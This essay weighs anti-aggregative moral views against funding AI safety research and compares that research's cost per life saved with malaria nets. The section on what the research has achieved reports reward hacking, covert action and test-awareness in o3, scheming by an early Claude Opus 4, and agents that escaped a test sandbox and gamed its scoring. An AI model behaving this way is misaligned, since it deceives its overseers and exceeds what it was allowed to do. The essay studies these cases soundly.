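| Ex post, no aggregation | Treat the ten | Fund the research, if the larger group wins when claims are equal |
| Ex post, relevant claims add up | Treat the ten | Fund the research |

Curran defends the difference between the two columns by arguing that an average has no moral importance of its own. In her view it matters when it shows what Arthur can reasonably expect to happen, and so what he can say to the people he doesn't help. Her opponents can answer that Arthur can tell the patients in the correlated case that he is taking a small chance of saving 100 million people. The two sides disagree about whether that could justify letting them die.

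### Two objections to Curran's argument

Longtermists could object that the starting risk in Arthur's case is unrealistically low. Curran replies that the strength of the citizens' claims depends on how much the research lowers the risk, so an equally small reduction in a much larger risk would leave their claims just as weak. She believes real projects for the far future have similarly small effects because nobody can reliably control what happens then.

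She allows for two exceptions. Some projects, such as leaving money in trust, might have a high probability of benefiting future people. And if the people at risk can expect to be very badly off, even a small improvement in their prospects might deserve extra weight.

This reply works better for the far future than for people alive today. Events thousands of years away are hard to control, but that doesn't show that research can have only a tiny effect on a danger expected within decades. If AI safety research lowered the citizens' risk by several percentage points, their claims would be tens of thousands of times stronger than in Curran's case, and the result of the sacrifice test might be different.

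Kacper Kowalczyk suggests changing the order of the ex post steps. Arthur could first ask whether the citizens' claims are relevant and discount them only afterwards. The undiscounted claims are claims to be saved from death, so they are as strong as the patients' claims and can be added up. Their total after discounting is equivalent to 50 deaths, which is enough to favour the research.

Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over a remote island. It would save many passengers a lot of time, but it creates a tiny risk that a falling plane will kill the island's only inhabitant. Nearly everyone would allow the flights. Under Kowalczyk's order of steps, though, the passengers' convenience would be irrelevant beside an undiscounted claim to be saved from death. The rule favours the research, but it has the serious drawback that no one could ever impose the slightest risk of death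 for a smaller benefit.

Curran's argument covers only what Arthur owes to other people. She says it doesn't count against reasons of self-interest, so the 100 million citizens could still pay for the research to protect themselves. Her argument therefore doesn't affect part of Shulman and Thornley's case, since they argue that Americans would gain from the spending they would pay for. But a government that cut hospital budgets to pay for the research would face Arthur's problem, because the loss would fall on the patients.

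### Whether high stakes change the answer

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when enough is at stake. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, replies that how the stakes are divided among people matters as well as their total size. Most people would accept a lie that saves ten lives, and each person saved has a stronger claim than the person lied to. Suppose instead that someone could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. With enough broken nails, the total harm would be enormous, but an anti-aggregationist would still save the person.

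Heikkinen also thinks that Greaves and MacAskill's examples of duties to provide tiny benefits prove little. On the most plausible anti-aggregative views, small benefits count when nothing much larger competes with them. A citizen may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die.

Two of Heikkinen's cases show where longtermists and anti-aggregationists disagree. Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment, which she can use to save one life now or to set up a foundation that will cure minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. Even though both outcomes are certain, anti-aggregationists say she should save the life. Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would hand cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research organisation, for a very small chance of greatly helping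 a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks that on the most plausible anti-aggregative views, Sarah should choose GiveDirectly.

The judgement about Sarah relies on comparing claims ex ante. Heikkinen defends this with a case adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails in 1% of children, so 10,000 will die, but nobody knows which ones. Vaccine B works for every child except 10,000 with a known gene, who will die. The death toll is the same, so someone who looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer either vaccine. Most people would choose A, because it gives each child a 99% chance of survival and no child is certain to die.

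But Heikkinen notes in a footnote that if the strongest ex ante claim always took priority, a government would have to sacrifice any number of statistical lives to save one identified person. Frick avoids this by treating the strongest claim as only one of the things that make an act right or wrong. Heikkinen agrees, and therefore assumes that Sarah's longtermist option is better in expected value, "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". Longtermists usually claim that the difference is overwhelming. Someone who shares Frick's view could therefore agree with Heikkinen about Sarah and still fund AI safety research if they believed Greaves and MacAskill's figures.

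Heikkinen also finds it plausible that coming into existence benefits a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty would. If so, this approach would favor the very poor even if a donation were certain to prevent extinction, because future people's claims would be weaker. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue that anti-aggregative views are false than to adapt to them, since those views would support hardly any longtermist projects.

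### If numbers never count

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from a stricter view that goes back to the philosopher John Taurek. In Taurek's example, six people will die without a medicine. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Taurek denied that it would be better to save the five, because it would be better for each of them and worse for David, and there is nobody for whom five survivors are better than one. Moreno follows Weyma Lübbe, who would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance. On this view, a donor who was certain that research would save 50 people should also toss a coin between them and the ten patients.

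Even someone with this view can have a reason to save the larger group if everyone agrees in advance to a policy of saving more people. Before the six people know how much medicine they will need, each is more likely to end up among the five than to be David, so the policy gives each a better chance of surviving.

The same reasoning could favour the research in Arthur's case if the patients come from the country at risk and he chooses his policy before anyone falls ill. Each citizen has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming one of the ten patients, and the research would lower her risk of death by 1 in 2 million, so she would be better off if Arthur committed to the research. But in Curran's case, the patients already know they are ill, so they have no reason to agree. Moreno thinks the reasoning also fails for future generations, because people alive now know they would lose.

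She still finds one way in which the size of the future matters. If numbers don't count, a donor should look for the people with the strongest claims, meaning those who would gain most from help or who are worst off. Most people who will ever live haven't been born yet, so the person with the worst life of all is probably among them. This would give a donor reason to focus on the far future if the chance of successfully helping someone were the same whenever they lived.

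A donor is much less likely to succeed in helping people in the far future, and Moreno uses two cases to show how correlated risks lower the chance of success further. In the first, 1,000 people are on a ship, and a rescuer can lower the chance that it sinks and drowns them all by 0.1 percentage points. In the second, 1,000 people have a disease, and a medicine lowers each person's independent risk of death by the same amount. Each action saves one life in expectation, but the rescuer has only a 0.1% chance of saving anyone, while the medicine has a 63% chance of saving at least one patient.

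Moreno argues that work on AI alignment resembles the ship, because a misaligned superintelligence would affect all future people together. She tentatively recommends that donors concentrate on the near to medium term, because future people with very strong claims may live then and donors still have a fair chance of helping them. She accepts that non-aggregationists can support work on extinction risks if it is likely enough to succeed, but she doesn't say how likely it has to be. A reader can therefore accept her argument and still disagree with her about AI safety research.

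### What else the view would rule out

A rule that requires Arthur to treat the ten patients also applies to many things that governments and charities already do. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* examines these cases under contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is allowed by principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them individually.

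In a case Curran calls Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. We can either give them all a cheap pill that removes the risk or spend the same money on a treatment that is almost certain to cure one man who already has the disease. If the risks are independent, the pill is practically certain to save thousands of people, about 5,000 on average. But a contractualist who looks at prospects has to cure the one man, because his claim is much stronger than any one person's claim to the pill. Curran acknowledges that much of public health is like the pill.

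Putting the strongest claim first does not always favour the health programmes that save the most lives, as malaria nets show. On GiveWell's 2023 figures for Uganda, a net lowers a young child's risk of death by about 0.65 percentage points over two years, or 1 in 150. On a fully non-aggregative ex ante view, Arthur would have to treat the ten patients instead of buying nets, even though nets would avert about 240 deaths for the $1 million. Nets do better on the other views. Someone might well be allowed to refuse a 1-in-150 risk of death to save a stranger, so the children's claims may pass the sacrifice test. Malaria also kills children one by one, so a donor can be confident of saving many of them, which makes their claims strong ex post.

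Correlated dangers are a problem for every version of the view. In Curran's example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger, averting 5,000 expected deaths, but the money could instead treat one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. It seems obvious that a government may protect the city, and probably that it must. But the case has the same structure as Arthur's, so contractualists appear committed to treating Donald. Curran admits this would be very hard for them to accept, and she offers two replies on their behalf.

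The first reply is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. Suppose a government can either save one life or take a ticket in a lottery with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 100,000 people. One ticket will almost certainly save nobody. But if the government enters 1,000 independent lotteries, it has a 63% chance of winning at least one, and with 4,600 it has a 99% chance. The people it would save then have strong ex post claims. Curran thinks longtermists can't use this reply, because their projects are so unlikely to succeed that they would need an impossible number of them. With donations like Arthur's, they would need about 1.4 million independent ones for an even chance of averting a catastrophe, and would have to let 14 million patients die.

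She sees two weaknesses in this reply. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but if claims can't be aggregated, one certain death still outweighs any number of claims discounted by 30%. Partial aggregation would solve this problem. Second, a useless project could become justified by joining a successful programme, as long as it didn't do much harm or cost too much.

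Her second reply is that earthquake engineering and longtermist projects have a small chance of saving lives for different reasons. Engineers know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes, and their work is unlikely to save lives this year only because an earthquake is unlikely. The chance that their work will be needed rises over a longer period. Longtermist projects, she says, have a small chance of success because nobody knows how to influence the far future, and waiting doesn't change that.

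This distinction doesn't fit Curran's own example well. Arthur's research halves the danger, so it is quite effective, but it will probably save nobody because the catastrophe is so unlikely. In that respect it resembles the engineering project more than the longtermist projects she describes. The reply also works only over a very long period when the disaster is rare. If the volcano had a 0.05% chance of erupting each year, there would still be only a 39% chance of an eruption in the next thousand years.

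Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She accepts that a reader could take the conflict as evidence against anti-aggregative views, since a theory that forbids people to guard against natural disasters may give too little weight to what is at stake. She still believes that the bystander must save the man in Late Train and that people must at least be allowed to work on catastrophic risks. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently support both judgements.

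## What AI safety research must achieve to match health spending per life saved

Arthur's advisers tell him how many expected deaths the research would avert, but a real donor has to estimate this. If the donor cares only about people alive today, the question is whether a dollar spent on AI safety research averts more expected deaths than a dollar spent on malaria nets. The answer depends on how likely AI is to kill those people and how much of that risk the money removes.

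### What a life is worth and what saving one costs

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, value each life at roughly $10 million, which is what Americans would pay to avert a death. GiveWell's $4,100 for nets in the DRC is what it costs to avert one, so neither paper shows that AI safety research is more cost-effective than health spending.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarized Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers. The post was titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's argument. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was writing for policymakers, who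 already use the value of a statistical life and count mainly their own citizens.

That is a fair defence of Jones. But the commenter's ratio doesn't show that AI safety research saves fewer lives per dollar, either. The $10 million is the maximum cost per life that passes the test, so a project that passes could cost far less. The American test also excludes about 96% of the people a worldwide catastrophe could kill. To compare the research with nets, a donor needs to know the research's actual cost per death averted among everyone alive today.

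### The break-even point

Suppose a health programme averts a death for *h* dollars and the world has *N* people, about 8.2 billion. To match the programme, a budget of *B* dollars for AI safety research must lower each person's probability of death by

**required reduction = *B* / (*h* × *N*)**

If health spending averts one death per $5,000, then $1 billion averts 200,000 deaths. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety research has to lower everyone's risk of death by 200,000 / 8.2 billion, which is 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 41,000. If each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 1%, the research has to remove 0.24% of that risk.

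GiveWell's latest figures give one target above this and one below it. The DRC grant averts a death for $4,100, so to match it the research must avert 244,000 expected deaths, a reduction in risk of 0.0030 percentage points. Extra money in 2026 is more likely to go to a programme near GiveWell's minimum standard, which averts a death for about $11,000. To match that, the research must avert 91,000 expected deaths, a reduction of 0.0011 percentage points.

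| Each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe | Share of it that $1 billion must remove if health spending averts a death for $4,100 | Share if the cost is $5,000 | Share if the cost is $11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

These shares look small, but people may judge the same rate differently at different scales. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk that everyone dies averts 8,200 expected deaths, and averting that many with bed nets would cost about $34 million. In a forum exchange, one writer was confident that $30 million of safety spending could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Another replied that the same rate means paying $3 billion for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, and he didn't find it obvious that the field could beat that.

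The break-even point also gives every death equal weight. A young child saved by a net may have 60 healthy years ahead, while the average person alive today might have 40. A donor who counts years of life should therefore require AI safety research to reduce risk by about 50% more, or 0.0045 percentage points per $1 billion, to match nets that save a life for $4,100.

The timing of a catastrophe matters more. Many forecasts give the risk for a whole century, but someone who counts only people alive now can't count all of it. On Shulman and Thornley's American figures, people alive now would receive about 80% of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Their share would be tiny for one in 2090, because most of them will have died of other causes by then and the rest will be old. Anyone who counts only these people and expects the danger late in the century has little reason to prefer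 the research to bed nets.

### The cost-benefit results as a cost per life

If the $400 billion package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume, it averts at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at up to $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, their preferred estimate, it averts 25 million expected deaths at $16,000 each. Even on the cautious estimate, the package passes the American test, though it costs $2.2 million per *American* life saved. But it costs about 20 times as much per life saved as malaria nets on the cautious estimate, and four times as much on the preferred one.

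Those conversions somewhat understate the package's value for money. If the package cost its itemised $319.6 billion and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the preferred estimate would be $7,800 per life saved, less than for a health programme near GiveWell's minimum.

AI safety and governance receive only about 3% of the money, though, so the package's average is a poor guide to theirs. To match bed nets at $4,100 per death averted, their $10 billion would have to avert 2.4 million expected deaths. That would require lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.049 percentage points, which is about 25 times the reduction that makes the same $10 billion worthwhile for Americans and half of what Shulman and Thornley cautiously expect from the whole package.

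In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points, which averts 20.5 million expected deaths worldwide at about $1.5 million each. Early spending averts more deaths per dollar in his model than later spending, but even the first dollar averts deaths at about $1.1 million each, roughly 270 times the cost per death averted with nets.

Of Jones's 10 million simulation runs, none in the main set can favour the research over nets, even though they cover much more favourable values than his baseline. The most favourable combination in the main set's ranges is a 2% risk, all of it removable, with a year's GDP removing 99% of it. The first dollar spent then averts deaths at about $41,000 each, ten times the cost with nets. Raising the initial risk to 10%, the top of his wider range, lowers this to about $8,200.

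Jones's results can't settle a donor's choice between AI safety research and bed nets, because the ranges he assumed for the research's effectiveness determine the answer. For the same reason, the results aren't evidence that the research is expensive. He measured effectiveness by what spending a whole year's GDP on the research would achieve, and under his formula the first billion dollars can't achieve much more per dollar than the first trillion. Supporters of the research think the first few billion would achieve far more per dollar than his formula allows.

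### Why forum estimates come out near $375

Their estimates can be thousands of times lower than Jones's. One calculation that circulated among effective altruists put the cost at $375 per present life saved. It starts from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. The writer assumed 30 years of such spending and applied the 1% to Ord's 10% risk:

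**$3 billion / (8 billion people × 10% × 1%) = $375 per expected death averted**

The table puts this beside the other estimates, all of them converted to what $1 billion buys.

| Source of the estimate | Reduction in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a year of US GDP, baseline | 0.000008 | 8.2 billion | $1.5 million |
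| Catastrophe package, cautious | 0.00025 | 5 billion | $80,000 |
| Catastrophe package, preferred | 0.00125 | 5 billion | $16,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's inputs for AI | 0.001 | 8.2 billion | $12,200 |
| Forum calculation | 0.033 | 8 billion | $375 |

Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, while the forum writer assumes it takes $3 billion. His estimated cost per life is still much lower because he starts from a risk of 10% and they deliberately start from 0.1%.

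The $375 figure differs from the other estimates mainly because it assumes that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, removing 1% costs about $74 billion, and on Jones's baseline it costs more than $1 trillion. If $3 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, the cost per life saved rises to $3,750, almost the same as for nets. If each person's risk of death is also 1% instead of 10%, the cost is $37,500.

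That assumption has very little support. The forum writer wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or a full percentage point, which would have given $37.50 per life. He also picked the number of years of spending himself. He called the comparison rough and concluded that strongly preferring work on existential risks to global health may require caring about future people.

The same discussion produced a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for preventing existential risks in general. The range came from a proposed fund's target of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. A critic pointed out that a price funders say they would be willing to pay doesn't show that any project is available at that price. Treating the target as an actual cost repeats the confusion over the $10 million figure for a life, but this time the error favours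 the research.

In a more cautious exchange, two participants considered what $500 million would do. One multiplied four guesses: an 80% chance of human-level AI in our lifetime, a 5% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction, and a 1% share of the problem that the money would solve. The result is a 0.004 percentage point reduction in extinction risk, or 320,000 expected deaths averted at about $1,600 each. This is about three times as cost-effective as health spending at $5,000 per life, but both participants thought the comparison was too close to call. Halving any two of the guesses would make health spending the better choice.

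Averages can also mislead donors, who need to know what the next dollar would achieve. According to Impatient_Longtermist, the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, so a billion dollars would have lasted about ten years at that rate. Another forum participant guessed that once funders had spent tens of billions on existential risks, further donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion. If early spending averted deaths at $375 each, the later donations would avert them at $3,750 to $37,500 each.

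### How large the risk is

The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median in 2023 was 5%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

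The results are new, but the answers date from December 2024. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and they may worry more or less than those who didn't. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because it invited people who had published at academic venues and those companies now publish there less. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which 30% of 103 researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That poll was small, and it asked how plausible the danger was, so there is no good way to turn the answers into probabilities.

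Researchers' answers depend considerably on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report. In the new survey, AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and researchers saw an even chance of this by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two descriptions are so similar in meaning that the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why it is so large. The estimated probabilities of catastrophe may be no more reliable than these dates.

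It matters at least as much who answers:

- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question before the event began. The median response was between 40% and 60%.
- In February 2026, 59 people who had signed up for a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.
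- More than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concerns in another survey, and only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio notes that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about other problems from day to day.

Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), though they don't all refer to the same kind of disaster. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In an interview in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural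 networks, said 10% within a decade was not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary so widely that the choice of estimate alone can decide the comparison with nets. In a forecasting tournament that brought together subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. At one in a million, a project that removed the entire risk would avert about 7,700 expected deaths, which nets could do for $32 million. At 37%, a project costing $1 billion would match nets by removing less than one ten-thousandth of the risk.

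Even the survey median of 10% can't be used directly in the break-even table, because the question set no deadline and included disasters in which people lose control of their future but stay alive. If half of that 10% is the risk of disasters soon enough to affect most people now living, and half of those disasters would kill nearly everyone, each person's risk of death is 2.5%. To match nets at $4,100 per life saved, $1 billion would have to eliminate 0.12% of that risk.

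People's estimates of the risk are tied to their views of what research can achieve, so a higher estimate does not always make the research a better buy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is above 95%, argues that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Someone who agrees may expect little from another billion dollars of technical research and want to stop the companies instead. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may also see little for a donor to add, because they expect developers to solve most of the problems anyway. Extra research is worth most to people who think the problem can be solved, but not in time without more money.

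### What the research has been shown to do

Nobody can observe how much AI safety research lowers the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting to see whether one happens wouldn't help much. If the risk is 1% per decade and $1 billion of research lowers it just enough to match bed nets in expected lives saved per dollar, the chance of a decade without catastrophe rises from 99% to 99.003%, so a donor could learn almost nothing from a safe decade about whether the research had worked.

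Researchers can show progress on problems in existing systems. They have documented many cases of AI systems doing what earned a reward instead of what their developers wanted. Shulman and Thornley mention one system that paused Tetris forever so that it could not lose, and another that used a camera angle to convince human judges that a robot hand was completing its task. They think such failures have had few consequences because developers could shut the system down or change its reward. They expect both to become harder as systems come to understand and act in the wider world.

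Training can also make bad behaviour much rarer in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of rules against covert action before acting. The share of test cases in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. If the risk of catastrophe were proportional to that rate, the training would have removed 97% of it. But the model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, which may account for part of the fall. Shulman and Thornley point out that a powerful system with aims of its own would have reason to perform well in training and hide those aims until it could act on them. Developers could therefore see the same good test results from a safe system and from one that hid its aims well.

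Other tests have affected what a company released. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived and schemed too often in Apollo's tests, and Anthropic trained the model further before release. Even with an effect this direct, a donor trying to estimate the expected deaths averted would need to know whether Anthropic would have found the problem itself and how likely the early version was to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe was presumably very unlikely, and the main benefit may be that such checks become a habit before systems are more dangerous.

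Investigators can also find out what went wrong after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that roughly 700 of 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to game it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down. The investigation plausibly contributed to this, but nobody can say how much, or whether the companies will slow down.

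Breaking a grant into steps shows which parts of the estimate such evidence could improve. To match nets at $4,100 per life saved, a $10 million grant must avert about 2,400 expected deaths, so it needs a 1 in 3.4 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Suppose it has a 10% chance of producing a method that nobody else would have found in time, and a 10% chance that developers then adopt the method. The adopted method must then have at least a 1 in 34,000 chance of stopping a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Experience with past grants can inform the first two figures, but for the third a donor has only arguments about how a catastrophe might come about. Guesses ranging from 1 in 340,000 to 1 in 3,400 would make the grant anywhere from a tenth as good as nets to ten times as good.

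### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Some of this work might raise the risk. A method that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them more useful, and so more profitable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to teach systems what humans want. It then became a standard step in turning language models into chatbots, and those chatbots brought a great deal of money into the industry. With more money, companies can build larger systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe.

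Research could also do harm by giving developers false confidence. Shulman and Thornley note that in a race, the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. A partial fix could be worse than no fix if it persuades a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

A chance of harm can make research cost more per death averted than nets, even if the research is more likely to help. Suppose $1 billion of research has a 60% chance of lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. If the research were certain to help, it would avert deaths at about $1,200 each, less than a third of the cost with nets. With the chance of harm included, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points, and the cost rises to $6,100 per death averted.

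One reply is that companies need obedient products and would have developed these methods soon anyway. That may well be true of human feedback. But a donor who funded a method that companies would have found without the safety researchers is responsible for little of its safety benefit, as well as little of its harm. The reply therefore helps the case for the research only if donors speed up safety work more than they speed up everything else.

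Supporters can also choose work that is hard to sell, such as testing for dangerous abilities, investigating incidents or designing regulation. This seems the best answer for a donor, who can ask of each grant whether a company would pay for the result. Some danger remains because tests can also go wrong, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

Others disagree that faster progress is bad. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly, according to Portfolio. Someone who counts only people alive today also can't treat AI's faster arrival as purely a loss, because it could bring earlier cures, as in Jones's calculations about longer lives.

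Safety researchers' belief that their work reduces risk is only weak evidence that it does. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers of the same interview series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary (SMARTmania reports both remarks).

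The harm from a speed-up depends on how much people would have reduced the risk in the time lost. Suppose a new safety method removes 1% of the risk but brings dangerous systems forward by six months. If another year of preparation would have removed 2% of the risk, losing six months cancels the method's benefit. If it would have removed only 0.2%, the method keeps nine tenths of its benefit.

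## Whether many tiny risks add up to a strong claim

A donor who knew exactly how much a grant would lower everyone's risk would still have to decide whether millions of tiny reductions can outweigh a few certain deaths. Curran argues that on anti-aggregative views they can't, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid so small a risk. Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that on a partially aggregative view they can. He accepts that no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but thinks small risks of death should be treated differently from headaches.

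### Why a small risk of death might count

In his main case, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, and 100 Texans will certainly die without our help. We can either remove the New Yorkers' risk, which averts 800 expected deaths, or save the Texans.

Francis reaches his answer in two steps. He first imagines a lottery certain to kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random. We can save those 800 or save one Californian, Ted, who will otherwise die. Each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000. If that is too small to count beside a certain death, we have to save Ted and let 800 people die, which Francis thinks is clearly wrong. The same reasoning might require us to save Ted's left hand rather than the lives of a trillion people chosen at random from a quintillion.

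So the New Yorkers' claims must count when 800 of them are sure to die. The second step is that a New Yorker's claim can't depend on what happens to her neighbours. Her risk is 1 in 10,000 whether the lottery picks 800 victims or everyone lives or dies together. People who reject aggregation usually do so because they think we should consider each person's stake separately. Francis calls this requirement the Individualist Restriction. If a New Yorker's claim counts in the lottery, it must also count when the risk is correlated, and the same goes for the 100 million citizens in Arthur's case.

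An ex ante theorist can resist the argument by rejecting the first step and choosing to save Ted. An ex post theorist can instead reject the second step and hold that the strength of a claim depends on how the risks are correlated. Both replies create other problems.

### The rule Francis proposes

Francis stops treating the strength of a claim as a single quantity. On his rule, a claim can be strong in one respect and weak in another:

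- How much a claim weighs when we add it to others depends on the person's expected loss. A one-in-two-million risk of death weighs one two-millionth as much as a certain death.
- Whether it counts at all beside a stronger claim depends on the worst that could happen to the person, however unlikely that is.
- Whether it can stop weaker claims from counting depends on the person's expected loss again.

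We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total weight of claims that count. The worst that could happen to each of the 100 million citizens is death, so their claims count alongside the patients' claims. Together, the citizens' claims weigh as much as 50 certain deaths (100,000,000 × 1/2,000,000), and the patients' claims weigh as much as about ten, so Arthur should fund the research. If there were fewer than 20 million citizens, he should treat the patients.

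The rule also avoids the problem with Kowalczyk's proposal, which would have banned flights over a remote island because of a tiny risk to its only inhabitant. The islander's claim counts, but her expected loss is too small to exclude the passengers' convenience, so the flights can go ahead. Harry must still cross the road to help the choking child, because the child's probable death weighs far more than the tiny risk to Harry. Risky Rescue therefore gives us no reason to prefer the sacrifice test to Francis's rule.

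But suppose we can either stop someone from killing a randomly chosen Californian or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so under the rule nobody's claim is strong enough to stop the migraines from counting, and if there are enough Texans, we should prevent the migraines. The philosopher Joe Horton finds it bizarre to accept this while insisting that no number of migraines could outweigh the death of a known person.

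Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015, and the screens on planes account for 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop. If production instead poisoned several known people who have a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. Francis is probably right that people react differently to the two cases. But they may do so only because they can't picture the victims of pollution, which wouldn't justify treating those deaths differently.

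Francis also needs a way to decide who bears each risk. Suppose a virus will kill Superman, and all we know is that he is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could say that Superman faces certain death, or that Clark and Bruce each face a 50% risk, and the rule can give different answers depending on which description we use. Francis has a solution only for cases where everyone involved has the same information.

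### When an ex post view rejects what is best for everyone

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses a vaccine case from Johann Frick that makes trouble for ex post views. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, then each child's expected well-being is:

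- with the first vaccine, 8;
- with the second vaccine, 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

A parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second vaccine. But about 1,000 children would then die, and at least one death is practically certain. On a non-aggregative ex post view, that child's claim is stronger than anyone's claim to keep the use of a leg, so we have to give all the children the vaccine that is worse for each of them in expectation.

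*Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) argues against ex post views by breaking the group's choice into individual ones. A doctor with one patient may do what is best for that patient in expectation, and vaccinating a million children can consist of a million such choices. An ex post theorist who approves each injection but condemns the whole programme has to explain why the programme is wrong if each injection is acceptable. Hare concludes that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody. Rüger notes that T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism was originally ex post, has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

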